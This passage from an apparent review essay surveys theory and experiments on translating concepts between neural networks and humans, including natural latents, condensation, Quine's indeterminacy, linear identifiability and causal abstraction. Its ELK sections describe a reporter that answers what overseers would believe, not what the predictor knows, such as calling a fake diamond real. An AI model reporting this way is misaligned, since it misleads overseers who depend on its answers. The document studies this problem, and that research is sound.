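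The looser measure allows latents that no observation determines. For example, a room's temperature might affect both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. The mirror might reveal everything that the skin could about the temperature without determining the temperature itself. Such a latent is called stochastic, and one that each part of the data nearly determines is called deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, tried to prove that whenever the first kind exists, so does the second, with comparable errors. In this example, the deterministic latent might be whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. One step of the proof was invalid, and *Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026. A comment on the new proof explains why the comparison has to allow a trade-off between mediation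 error and redundancy error. A stochastic latent can be defined by choosing at random between two coarse descriptions, which isn't possible for a deterministic latent. A deterministic latent that had to match the stochastic one's mediation error exactly might therefore have a much larger redundancy error.

This result is useful in practice because stochastic natural latents are easier to find. Researchers can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

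### Condensation

A natural latent has to account for everything its parts share, so one might not exist when some information is shared by only some of the parts. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both contain two independent fair bits, C and D, while X₃ contains only C, and each also has some private noise. A natural latent over all three could depend only on C, since X₃ contains no information about D. But X₁ and X₂ still share D given C, so C doesn't mediate and no exact natural latent exists.

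Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with such cases by labelling each latent with the set of observations it contributes to. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small for every possible set of questions. Compressing everything into one notebook would minimise storage, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it for each question. Writing a separate notebook for each answer would repeat whatever the answers have in common.

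Formally, Y_A is the latent that contributes to exactly the observations in the set A. Most of these latents are usually empty. Together, the latents that contribute to an observation must determine it exactly. If X_S stands for the observations that a visitor asks about, the conditioned score is

χ(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_B with B strictly larger than A and containing it),

where the sum covers every A that overlaps S. The conditioning reflects the fact that the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, and can use them to decode the specific ones. The score can never be lower than H(X_S), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this entropy for every S.

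In an example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin chooses the topic "animals" or "tools", and each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Any two of the words have three bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Storing two words separately takes four bits, because each contains the topic. Storing the topic once, in a label shared by all three words, reduces this to three. If only the second and third words share the label, answering a question about the first two takes four bits again, because the topic must also be stored with the first word.

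In a perfect condensation, each observation must determine every latent that contributes to it, as a single word here reveals the topic. The latents must also depend on one another only through the more general latents above them.

As Demski notes, some data have no condensation that is close to perfect. A simple example is two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so no informative latent could be recovered from each of two bits on its own. If the three bits are stored separately, answering a question about all of them requires reading three bits, although their joint entropy is only two.

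Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree once each latent is grouped with all the more general latents above it. Each group in one model and the corresponding group in the other are functions of each other. Individual latents may still differ. In Kirchner's example, one agent might store "dog" for the first word, while another stores "second word on the list". Both have the same conditioned score, but the second agent's note determines the first agent's only when combined with the topic.

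When condensations are only approximate, information can leak into neighbouring latents. The general theorem therefore allows a slightly larger collection of latents from the second model, and it bounds the remaining uncertainty by how far that model departs from the required pattern of dependence.

Natural latents are a special case of condensations. A natural latent Λ over several observations becomes a condensation, with at most twice the error, if we label Λ as contributing to all the observations, use each observation as its own specific latent, and leave the remaining latents empty. Applying the agreement theorem to two such condensations recovers the result that two natural latents determine each other.

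In the other direction, one can take any group of observations in a condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. This collection is a weak natural latent, which means one can recover it after leaving out any one observation, but not necessarily from a single observation. In the earlier example, the collection is (C, D), which one can recover from any two of the three observations. The collection is an ordinary natural latent when the latents that contribute to every observation in the group already contain everything the observations share. The example doesn't meet this condition because only two of the observations contain D.

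### One concept to one, or a few to one

Perfect condensation requires a single observation to reveal every latent behind it, which is rarely realistic. Almost perfect condensation is a weaker property. It requires that each latent is nearly determined by a large enough number of the observations it contributes to, that few latents contribute to any one observation, and that the pattern of dependence holds approximately.

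Suppose someone draws several biased dice from a bag. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die appears in many observations. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums nearly determine every bias. The latents are the biases, plus a separate latent for the chance element in each observation. If no two dice appear in nearly the same set of observations, two agents who both condense these data well will have latents that match one to one. If two of the dice usually appear together, one agent might merge their biases into a single latent while another keeps them separate. A group of the second agent's latents then corresponds to one of the first agent's.

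A random walk gives a looser match. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each left or right with equal probability, and the observations are the positions after each step. One agent might condense them by recording the position after step 500, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might first split the walk at step 400 and continue from there. Both choices respect the pattern of dependence exactly, because given the position at a split, the earlier positions give no further information about the later ones.

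The first agent's record of step 500 may have no counterpart in the second agent's frame, but suppose the second agent has recorded steps 490 and 510. Without any records, the position at step 500 has a standard deviation of about 22 steps. Given these two records, the standard deviation falls to about 2. A few of the second agent's latents nearly determine one of the first agent's, and the same holds in reverse, but no one-to-one dictionary exists. So far, researchers have stated these results for almost perfect condensations mostly informally, without detailed published proofs.

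Ordinary scenes may resemble the walk more than the dice. For example, one latent might describe a tree's approximate position and shape, and others its individual branches. These levels separate cleanly if the branches are tiny compared with the tree. But when a major branch makes up a large part of the tree, an agent may need to see it to estimate the overall shape, and two agents could reasonably divide the information differently.

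### Do the assumptions hold?

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the observations. They had shown a year earlier, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), that near agreement isn't enough. Their example is a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits in either direction, but Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

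Some readers doubted that this is a flaw. Fifty bits is small compared with the message, but fifty bits of evidence is overwhelming, and a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a scientist describes the whole brain. If two agents each consider the other's theory nearly impossible, we might expect them to use different concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy, which is to construct a latent by redrawing each part from its distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message, but still disagree about which values to expect. A general bound holds for latents of this kind, but it becomes looser as the number of observed variables grows.

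*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a related theorem that can be used to check whether models agree. Suppose an analyst averages several models of share prices and finds that "market conditions" is a natural latent of the average. If it remains a natural latent when the analyst changes the weights in the average, it is also approximately natural under each model separately. A model that outputs random prices would fail this check.

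Overseers most need a translation when a model predicts the vault's camera better than they do, but its predictions then differ from theirs, so the assumption of equal predictions is hard to justify there. The redundancy condition also fails if the observations are sensor readings. Nobody can tell from footage of a perfect fake whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence isn't a natural latent between that footage and anything else. X₁ and X₂ could instead be parts of the vault itself, but the overseers and the model would then have to make the same predictions about things the overseers can't see.

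Both agents must also divide the observations in the same way. In the earlier example, X₁ = (C, A) and X₂ = (C, B). If an agent instead puts both copies of C in one part and A and B in the other, the two parts are independent and the natural latent is empty. Demski similarly notes that, in condensation, dividing raw experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He prefers to think of the given variables as questions of interest. This is sensible, but it means that two agents with different interests are not guaranteed to share concepts.

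A further difficulty is that neither condensation nor the natural latent conditions account for computing time. Condensation counts only how much the clerk has to fetch and ignores how long the clerk takes to work out the answer.

### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that networks will often come to represent natural latents without being trained to. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel can benefit from keeping it and discarding the rest. They support this with general evidence that networks converge on similar representations, including work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, but they don't measure mediation or redundancy errors in any network.

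However, Howe and Wingate (2026) found in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that language models can fail to merge different forms of the same concept in their training data, such as the same facts in English and Swahili. A model that learns a fact in English but can't use it in Swahili makes different predictions from a bilingual person, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair.

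Designers can also build the separation in. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) trains a compression system with three channels to separate the information that vision tasks share from what is specific to each task. Because the system's design imposes this separation, the result isn't evidence that ordinary networks develop it by themselves.

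Kirchner ran the most direct experiments so far, computing condensation scores for features from a small transformer and from GPT-2 small. Kirchner used 50,000 short texts for each dataset and read each model's activation at the last word. One set of features came from a sparse autoencoder, which learns many directions in the activations so that only a few are active for any one input. The others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and from random directions. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-no variable, labelled it with the word positions it correlated with, and compared the score with that of storing every word separately.

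| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight tokens with seven planted yes-no concepts | The sparse autoencoder came 86% of the way to the best possible score |
| Eight-word openings of children's stories | The sparse autoencoder did best, then PCA, then random directions |
| Five random words followed by a repeat of the first | PCA did best |
| Random 12-token passages from the web | No method differed from storing the tokens separately by more than about 0.1 bits |

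On the planted data, the score was best when each feature was active for 15% of the texts, which was the true rate of the planted concepts. In the third test, the shared concept was which of 50 possible words came first, a choice that carries 5.6 bits of information. PCA succeeded there because its features could carry more of this information than the sparse autoencoder's. The sparse autoencoder produced features such as "the first word is gym", each true of only about 2% of the texts, and four such features carry about 0.6 bits. PCA's features each picked out about a fifth of the words, and four such features could carry up to 2.9 bits if they were independent.

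The methods kept the same order when Kirchner varied the other settings, although the size of the gaps between them was less reliable. The result on web text shows how much depends on the choice of observations. Story openings have a regular structure, so their third words have something in common, but the third word of a random passage plays no particular role. Dividing such text by phrase or clause might reveal concepts that word positions obscure.

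None of these experiments tests the agreement theorem itself. Kirchner proposes testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best features agree in content and in the positions they describe.

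## How many different translations fit the same evidence?

Even when a translation exists, other translations may fit the same observations equally well. Philosophers studied this problem in human languages long before researchers encountered it in neural networks. Their arguments assume that a translator has only certain kinds of evidence, but researchers who can inspect a network's internals have more.

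### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when the speaker agrees or disagrees.

Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine would say that the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. But "gavagai" could apply to something other than rabbits, such as undetached rabbit parts or brief stages in a rabbit's life. These parts and stages are present whenever a rabbit is, so we can't tell from the speaker's answers whether "gavagai" applies to them or to rabbits.

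Pointing can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But to ask this, the linguist must already have translated "is the same as". If that phrase is instead translated as "is part of the same rabbit as", then "gavagai" can still mean "rabbit part" and fit the same answers.

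| Expression | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| "is the same as" | is the same as | belongs to the same rabbit as |
| The speaker's "yes" to the question about the ear and the foot | They belong to a single rabbit, seen twice | They are two parts of one rabbit |

A round-trip test would not expose either translation as wrong, since each leads back to the word it started from.

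Some parts of a language are easier to translate than others. If adding a certain word to short sentences makes speakers reject what they accepted and accept what they rejected, the linguist can safely translate it as "not". Whole sentences about visible things also match well between languages, and Quine's doubt about "gavagai" concerns the terms inside them. He made a stronger claim about sentences further from observation: two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and yet give translations that are not even roughly equivalent.

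Any working linguist will choose "rabbit". Quine later explained that linguists implicitly assume a short word probably refers to something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background. But he insisted that the choice has no objective basis, as *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts. He thought that a question about meaning has no answer if people's dispositions to speak don't settle it.

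Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, but Quine ruled out looking inside the speaker's head, even if it were possible, because he wanted to capture the usage that speakers share. He matched words to patterns of light on the eye rather than to animals, and he noted that a counterfeit rabbit could produce the same pattern as a real one. A translator trained on camera footage of the vault has the same problem.

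### Structure without labels

The relations between concepts might identify them, but not if the relations themselves are unknown, as Newman (1928) explained in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell had argued that people can know only the structure of the parts of the world they don't perceive. Two collections have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group of people.

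Suppose four people form a ring in which each knows two of the others. If we write "spoon", "river", "song" and "brick" in a circle and call the things named by neighboring words "linked", these four objects have the same structure as the people. The claim that four things have this structure under some relation is therefore true of any four things. Newman concluded that if we know only structure, we can learn only how many things the unperceived world contains.

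Newman argued that it would not help to exclude relations like "linked" that are just lists of pairs, because real relations are easy to find once the objects have names. If the names are a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" relates the first object to each of the others and relates no other pair. This relation is trivial, but it isn't an arbitrary list. Excluding it would mean counting only important relations, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. He thought Russell had to admit that we know at least one relation directly.

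In the ring of identical rooms where de Blanc's criterion fails, the effects of each action are given, so only a few rearrangements of the rooms fit the evidence. If the translator could also choose what counted as moving clockwise, many more would fit.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied a similar argument to everything that people believe. He relied on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that if a theory in standard first-order logic can be true, it can be true of a collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Set theory proves that the real numbers can't all be numbered this way. Yet by the theorem, set theory itself has an interpretation that uses only a collection that can be numbered. Under this interpretation, the result about the real numbers still holds because the numbering isn't in the collection.

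Putnam then added all of science and all possible measurements. If each measurement has finite precision, there are no more possible readings than whole numbers, so an unintended interpretation can agree with every reading and every theory. He concluded that the whole use of a language, including its links to measurement, doesn't fix a single intended interpretation.

A simpler version, which Putnam also used, reshuffles the objects that words refer to. Suppose "the diamond" refers to an egg in the kitchen, and "is in the vault" applies to the egg exactly when the diamond is in the vault. "The diamond is in the vault" is then true in the same situations as before. Any reshuffling works if we adjust all the other words to compensate.

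### Charity and naturalness

Most responses to these arguments add a constraint on interpretation. Quine himself accepted that a translation is probably wrong if it makes someone's statements startlingly false. He cited N. L. Wilson's principle of charity, which is to pick the referent that makes as many of a speaker's statements true as possible. Donald Davidson later built a theory of interpretation on charity. He argued that an interpreter has to treat speakers as mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise there would be no reason to think their words were about the things around them.

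Charity rules out many bad translations, such as one in which the speaker reports a river every time a rabbit passes. But it doesn't settle whether the speaker means rabbits or rabbit parts, because both translations make the same sentences true. Davidson accepted this result and thought it harmless. He compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts.

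Charity is riskier when the system being interpreted knows more than the interpreter. If a predictor represents a diamond as stolen but its overseers believe it is safe, charity favours a translation on which the predictor agrees with them.

Another response is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory. *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on his argument causality becomes one more relation open to interpretation.

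David Lewis rejected this reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that an interpretation must actually fit the causal facts, or whatever other facts determine reference, and not just make the sentence "reference depends on causes" come out true. The constraint he preferred was naturalness. Some collections of things, such as all electrons, have far more in common than others, such as a random assortment of eggs and rivers. On this view, the best interpretation balances making people's beliefs true against choosing natural referents. Lewis thought that the most natural properties are those that physics describes, and that everyday ones such as being a cat are less natural because they take longer to define in those terms.

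Lewis's reply is persuasive in the egg case, because the compensating definition of "is in the vault" has to mention the diamond anyway. It is less helpful in the vault case, because if naturalness means having a short definition in terms of the predictor's variables, the correct definition of "diamond" could be very long, and Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalising complex reporters applies again.

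### An answer that is true under some interpretation

One critic of ELK used this part of logic to describe training a reporter. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's internals are the objects, and training searches for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. Many interpretations may succeed, but only one maps "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds.

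More training data would eliminate many accidental matches. The critic was more worried about a reporter that predicts what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that such an interpretation exists for any consistent set of sentences. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the teacher would say that the diamond is there, so this reporter interprets "diamond" to include the fake and answers "yes". The answer is true under the reporter's interpretation but useless to the teacher. Requiring the reporter to use the same interpretation for every question would make this harder, but the critic doubted that training could enforce this.

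Some rival interpretations are harmless if overseers only read the reporter's answers. The egg interpretation, for example, gives every sentence the same truth value as the intended interpretation in every possible situation. But if overseers used it to edit the model, they might change the egg when they meant to change the diamond. For reporting, the dangerous interpretations are those that match the intended answers on the training questions but not on the fake diamond, and Quine's rabbit parts are not among them.

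The critic proposed training reporters on interpretability experts' answers and following each of the predictor's concepts from the point in training where it first appears. By analogy, the name "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others learned it from them, which nobody could work out from the word's current use alone.

### Two models with the same outputs

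For one common kind of network, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much freedom the outputs leave. The network turns an input x into an embedding f(x), and it also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as the next word or the label of an image. It then calculates the probability of each output as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers every possible output y′. The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This family includes GPT-style language models and ordinary image classifiers.

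For any invertible linear map A, replacing every f(x) by Af(x) and every g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the dot products unchanged. For example, f = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1) have dot product 3 + 2 = 5. If A = diag(2, ½), it doubles the first entry and halves the second, so the new embedding is (2, 1). The inverse transpose halves the first entry and doubles the second, so the new output vector is (1.5, 2). The dot product is still 3 + 2 = 5.

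No test of the model's outputs could distinguish these two versions, but the cosine similarity between the same two inputs can be very different in each. If a second input has the embedding (2, −1), its cosine similarity to (1, 2) is 0. After applying A, the two embeddings are (4, −½) and (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.83. A researcher who uses cosine similarity as a measure of related meaning would call the inputs unrelated in one version and closely related in the other. However, any linear probe for one version can be converted into one that gives the same results on the other.

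The linear identifiability theorem says that, apart from a shift in the output vectors, this is the only freedom there is. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, give a proof of this earlier result. Suppose two models have embeddings with M entries and give the same probability to every output for every input. If the first model also meets a condition called diversity, then a single invertible matrix A satisfies f(x) = Af′(x) for every input x. The inverse transpose of A relates the output vectors in the same way, once we subtract the vector of one reference output y₀ from the others in each model. (Adding the same vector to all the output vectors never changes the probabilities.)

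The proof is short. The log-odds of y against y₀ are

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for both models. M suitable choices of y give M equations, enough to solve for f(x) in terms of f′(x). The solution is the same linear map for every input.

Diversity ensures that there are enough suitable choices. It requires M outputs whose vectors, after subtracting the reference output's, are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It also requires M inputs whose embeddings meet the same condition. A classifier with two-entry embeddings and only the labels "dog" and "cat" has too few outputs. If g(cat) − g(dog) = (1, 0), the second entry of f(x) has no effect on the output, so it could contain anything, and there may be no linear map between two such models. Language models have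 plenty of outputs. GPT-2 chooses between about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its embeddings have on the order of a thousand entries.

This is much better than the philosophers' arguments might suggest, because two such models have a definite translation between them, which anyone could calculate from their output vectors. But the theorem covers only the last layer, and there are no comparable results yet for earlier layers. It also doesn't identify which direction in either model means "dog".

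### Two models with nearly the same outputs

In practice, no two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem doesn't extend to models whose probabilities are only close in KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell's channel example shows a similar weakness in natural latents.

Their construction rearranges the positions of the labels. In one model, for example, the vectors for five labels are spaced evenly around a circle in the order dog, cat, horse, ship, truck. Each vector has length ρ, and every photograph's embedding has length 1 and points directly at the correct label. In a second model, the order is dog, ship, cat, truck, horse. Each label now has different neighbours, and the photographs' embeddings have moved with their labels.

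Both models always rank the correct label first and differ only in how they rank the others. For a photograph of a dog, the first model ranks "cat" and "truck" as the most likely mistakes, while the second ranks "ship" and "horse" as the most likely.

| Length ρ of the label vectors | Probability of "dog" | Probability of each neighbouring label | KL divergence between the models (natural logarithms) |
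|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 18 | 99.999% | 0.0004% | 0.00016 |

As ρ grows, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the embeddings stay where they are. Even the best linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's has no predictive value, because it sends every point to the centre of the circle. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This measure is 1 if an invertible linear map relates two sets of embeddings and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

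KL divergence doesn't capture the difference because it weights each disagreement by how likely the label is. The usual training loss doesn't capture it either, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. So two models can both come as close as we like to a perfect training loss and still have very different embeddings.

Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models that does limit how dissimilar their embeddings can be. It rescales the logarithms of the probabilities and measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs and across labels. An unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. In their simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. They express each embedding as a list of log-odds and prove that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations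 is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in an embedding. Because the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for embeddings with two entries and about 0.00065 for embeddings with 768. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and it requires comparing every label but one.

They looked for the same rearrangement in real classifiers by training networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the embeddings to two dimensions so they could plot them. Photographs of the same class formed clusters, and "truck" was always next to "automobile". The cluster on the other side of "truck" was "ship" in one training run and "horse" in another. These two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

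This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, so their outputs were not close, and the bound on dissimilarity was uninformative. The networks also had to fit ten clusters into two dimensions, while networks with hundreds of dimensions have more room to place each class near all the classes it resembles. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can't infer similar representations from similar test scores.

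A second experiment suggests that wider networks may differ less from one another. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their direction from the centre. They used twenty random starts for each setting and kept only networks that were over 90% accurate. As they increased the layer width from 16 to 256 units, the average distance between the networks' outputs fell and their representations became more similar. The task was artificial, and the embeddings again had only two entries.

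### Matching any algorithm to any network

Outputs alone may fit too many translations, but researchers can also change a network's activations and observe what happens. In causal abstraction, they make corresponding changes to a network and an algorithm to test whether the network carries out that algorithm. If the algorithm describes the network well, changing one of the algorithm's variables should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

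A common toy task gives a network four items and asks whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test for it, researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activation into a new list of numbers, with some of the numbers assigned to each of the algorithm's variables. They then carry out an interchange intervention:

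1. Run the network on a base input where the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The correct answer is "no".
2. Run it on a second input where the first pair doesn't match.
3. Convert both activations with the alignment map, and copy the numbers assigned to "the first pair matches" from the second input to the base input.
4. Convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish.

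Neither pair now matches in the algorithm, so the answer should change to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new examples. In most work, the map is a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, this test can't fail. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map gives a perfect match:

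- One could number all the possible inputs, as with texts of finite length.
- Every input produces a different activation at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a unique activation, so the map can identify the input and output the value of each variable in the algorithm. After an intervention, the reverse map can find the answer the algorithm would give and select an activation that produces it. This only requires the network to have enough different activations. Newman's argument applies to activations just as it did to the spoon and the river, because we can find any structure if we are free enough to choose what counts as a variable.

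A map might exist and still be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the toy task, they used a three-layer network, and their flexible maps were reversible neural networks. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. Guessing would give about 50%, since the answer is always "yes" or "no". A network that has learned nothing has no algorithm to find, so much of that accuracy must have come from the map.

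Flexible maps also changed the conclusions about trained networks. Accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps, which would suggest that the network holds the results for the two pairs in its earlier layers, but the drop disappeared with a non-linear map.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or second named. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, which means the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

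The researchers repeated the test on the largest model at different stages of training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The maps reached 100% accuracy on new sentences, but those sentences used names that had appeared in training. Accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used separate sets of names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of any two people. A test with new names would therefore have revealed this failure, which the standard test missed.

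### What could single out one translation?

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which greatly reduces the number of candidate translations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If embeddings have 768 entries and there is no noise, 768 linearly independent pairs of activations determine a linear map between two models. No finite number of pairs can determine an unrestricted map, because its output on a new input could be anything.

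There is a good reason to require linearity at the last layer. The network uses only dot products to turn its final embedding into an output, so a concept that takes a non-linear calculation to extract can't affect the output as a separate quantity. This reason doesn't apply to earlier layers, because later layers can do non-linear calculations on what they receive. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts encoded non-linearly. Linear probes alone can't prove that all concepts are linear, because they would miss the exceptions.

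The Pythia results give some indirect support for linear maps, because the maps' accuracy depended on whether the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a linear map may add something the model lacks.

Preferring simple maps is less rigid than banning non-linear ones, but there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Researchers who train probes have debated this for years. They have tried limiting how much a probe can memorise, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe along with its errors, but neither method settled the debate. One practical check is to try the same type of map on a network with random weights. If it can find an algorithm there, finding the same algorithm in a trained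 network is not evidence that training put it there. Passing this check shows that a type of map isn't powerful enough to succeed on every network, but not that a particular map is correct.

Natural latents restrict the concepts instead of the map between them, by requiring that each concept can be inferred from every part of the data. This helps only if the concept people care about meets that condition. Some methods that look only for linear directions, such as sparse autoencoders, can still return different features when researchers retrain them from a new starting point.

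Linearity and simplicity also don't distinguish "dog" from "collar" if every dog in the data wears one, since both may be simple linear features. The same is true of a reporter for the vault. If the predictor has a direction for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person watching would think the diamond is there", a linear map can read either, and it might need no more parameters for the second than for the first.

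## Do separately trained models arrive at the same concepts?

Training might remove some of this freedom by itself. If capable models all came to represent their inputs in nearly the same way, researchers who found a concept in one model could look for it in the corresponding place in another. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether models are converging in this way.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

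*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, the shadows are the photographs and sentences that models learn from.

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 vision models on 19 image classification tasks and compared the models' embeddings of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks had embeddings more similar to one another than the weaker models did. The team then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its embeddings resembled those of the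 vision models.

The similarity was low in absolute terms, with a highest score of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve many tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should make large models less likely to use their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

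They also gave a mathematical argument for contrastive learners, which are models trained to recognise which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under idealised conditions, the best embedding f satisfies

f(x)·f(y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + constant,

where P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. If beaches and boats each appear in 1% of observations and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that either identifies the event. The ratio is then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both models learn the same dot products.

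Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They expect such differences in information to limit how similar two models can become, and they found that longer captions raised the similarity scores.

### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two models by looking at how each relates the same inputs to one another, because the individual numbers in the models' activations have no common meaning and can't be compared directly. They often call the similarity they measure "representational alignment", a term unrelated to AI alignment.

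Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. For each model, one subtracts the average embedding and makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is the cosine similarity between the tables. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. It doesn't ignore uneven stretching, so it can give a low score to two models whose embeddings differ by an invertible linear map and whose outputs are identical.

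Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures only local structure. For each input, researchers list the k closest other inputs in each model and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average count divided by k. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so their top score of 0.16 means that the two lists shared 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each model embeds an input as a single number. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

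| First model | Second model | Overlap (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0, wolf 1, car 10, truck 11, rose 20, tulip 21, flute 30, oboe 31 | rose 0, tulip 1, dog 10, wolf 11, flute 20, oboe 21, car 30, truck 31 | 1 | Almost 0 |
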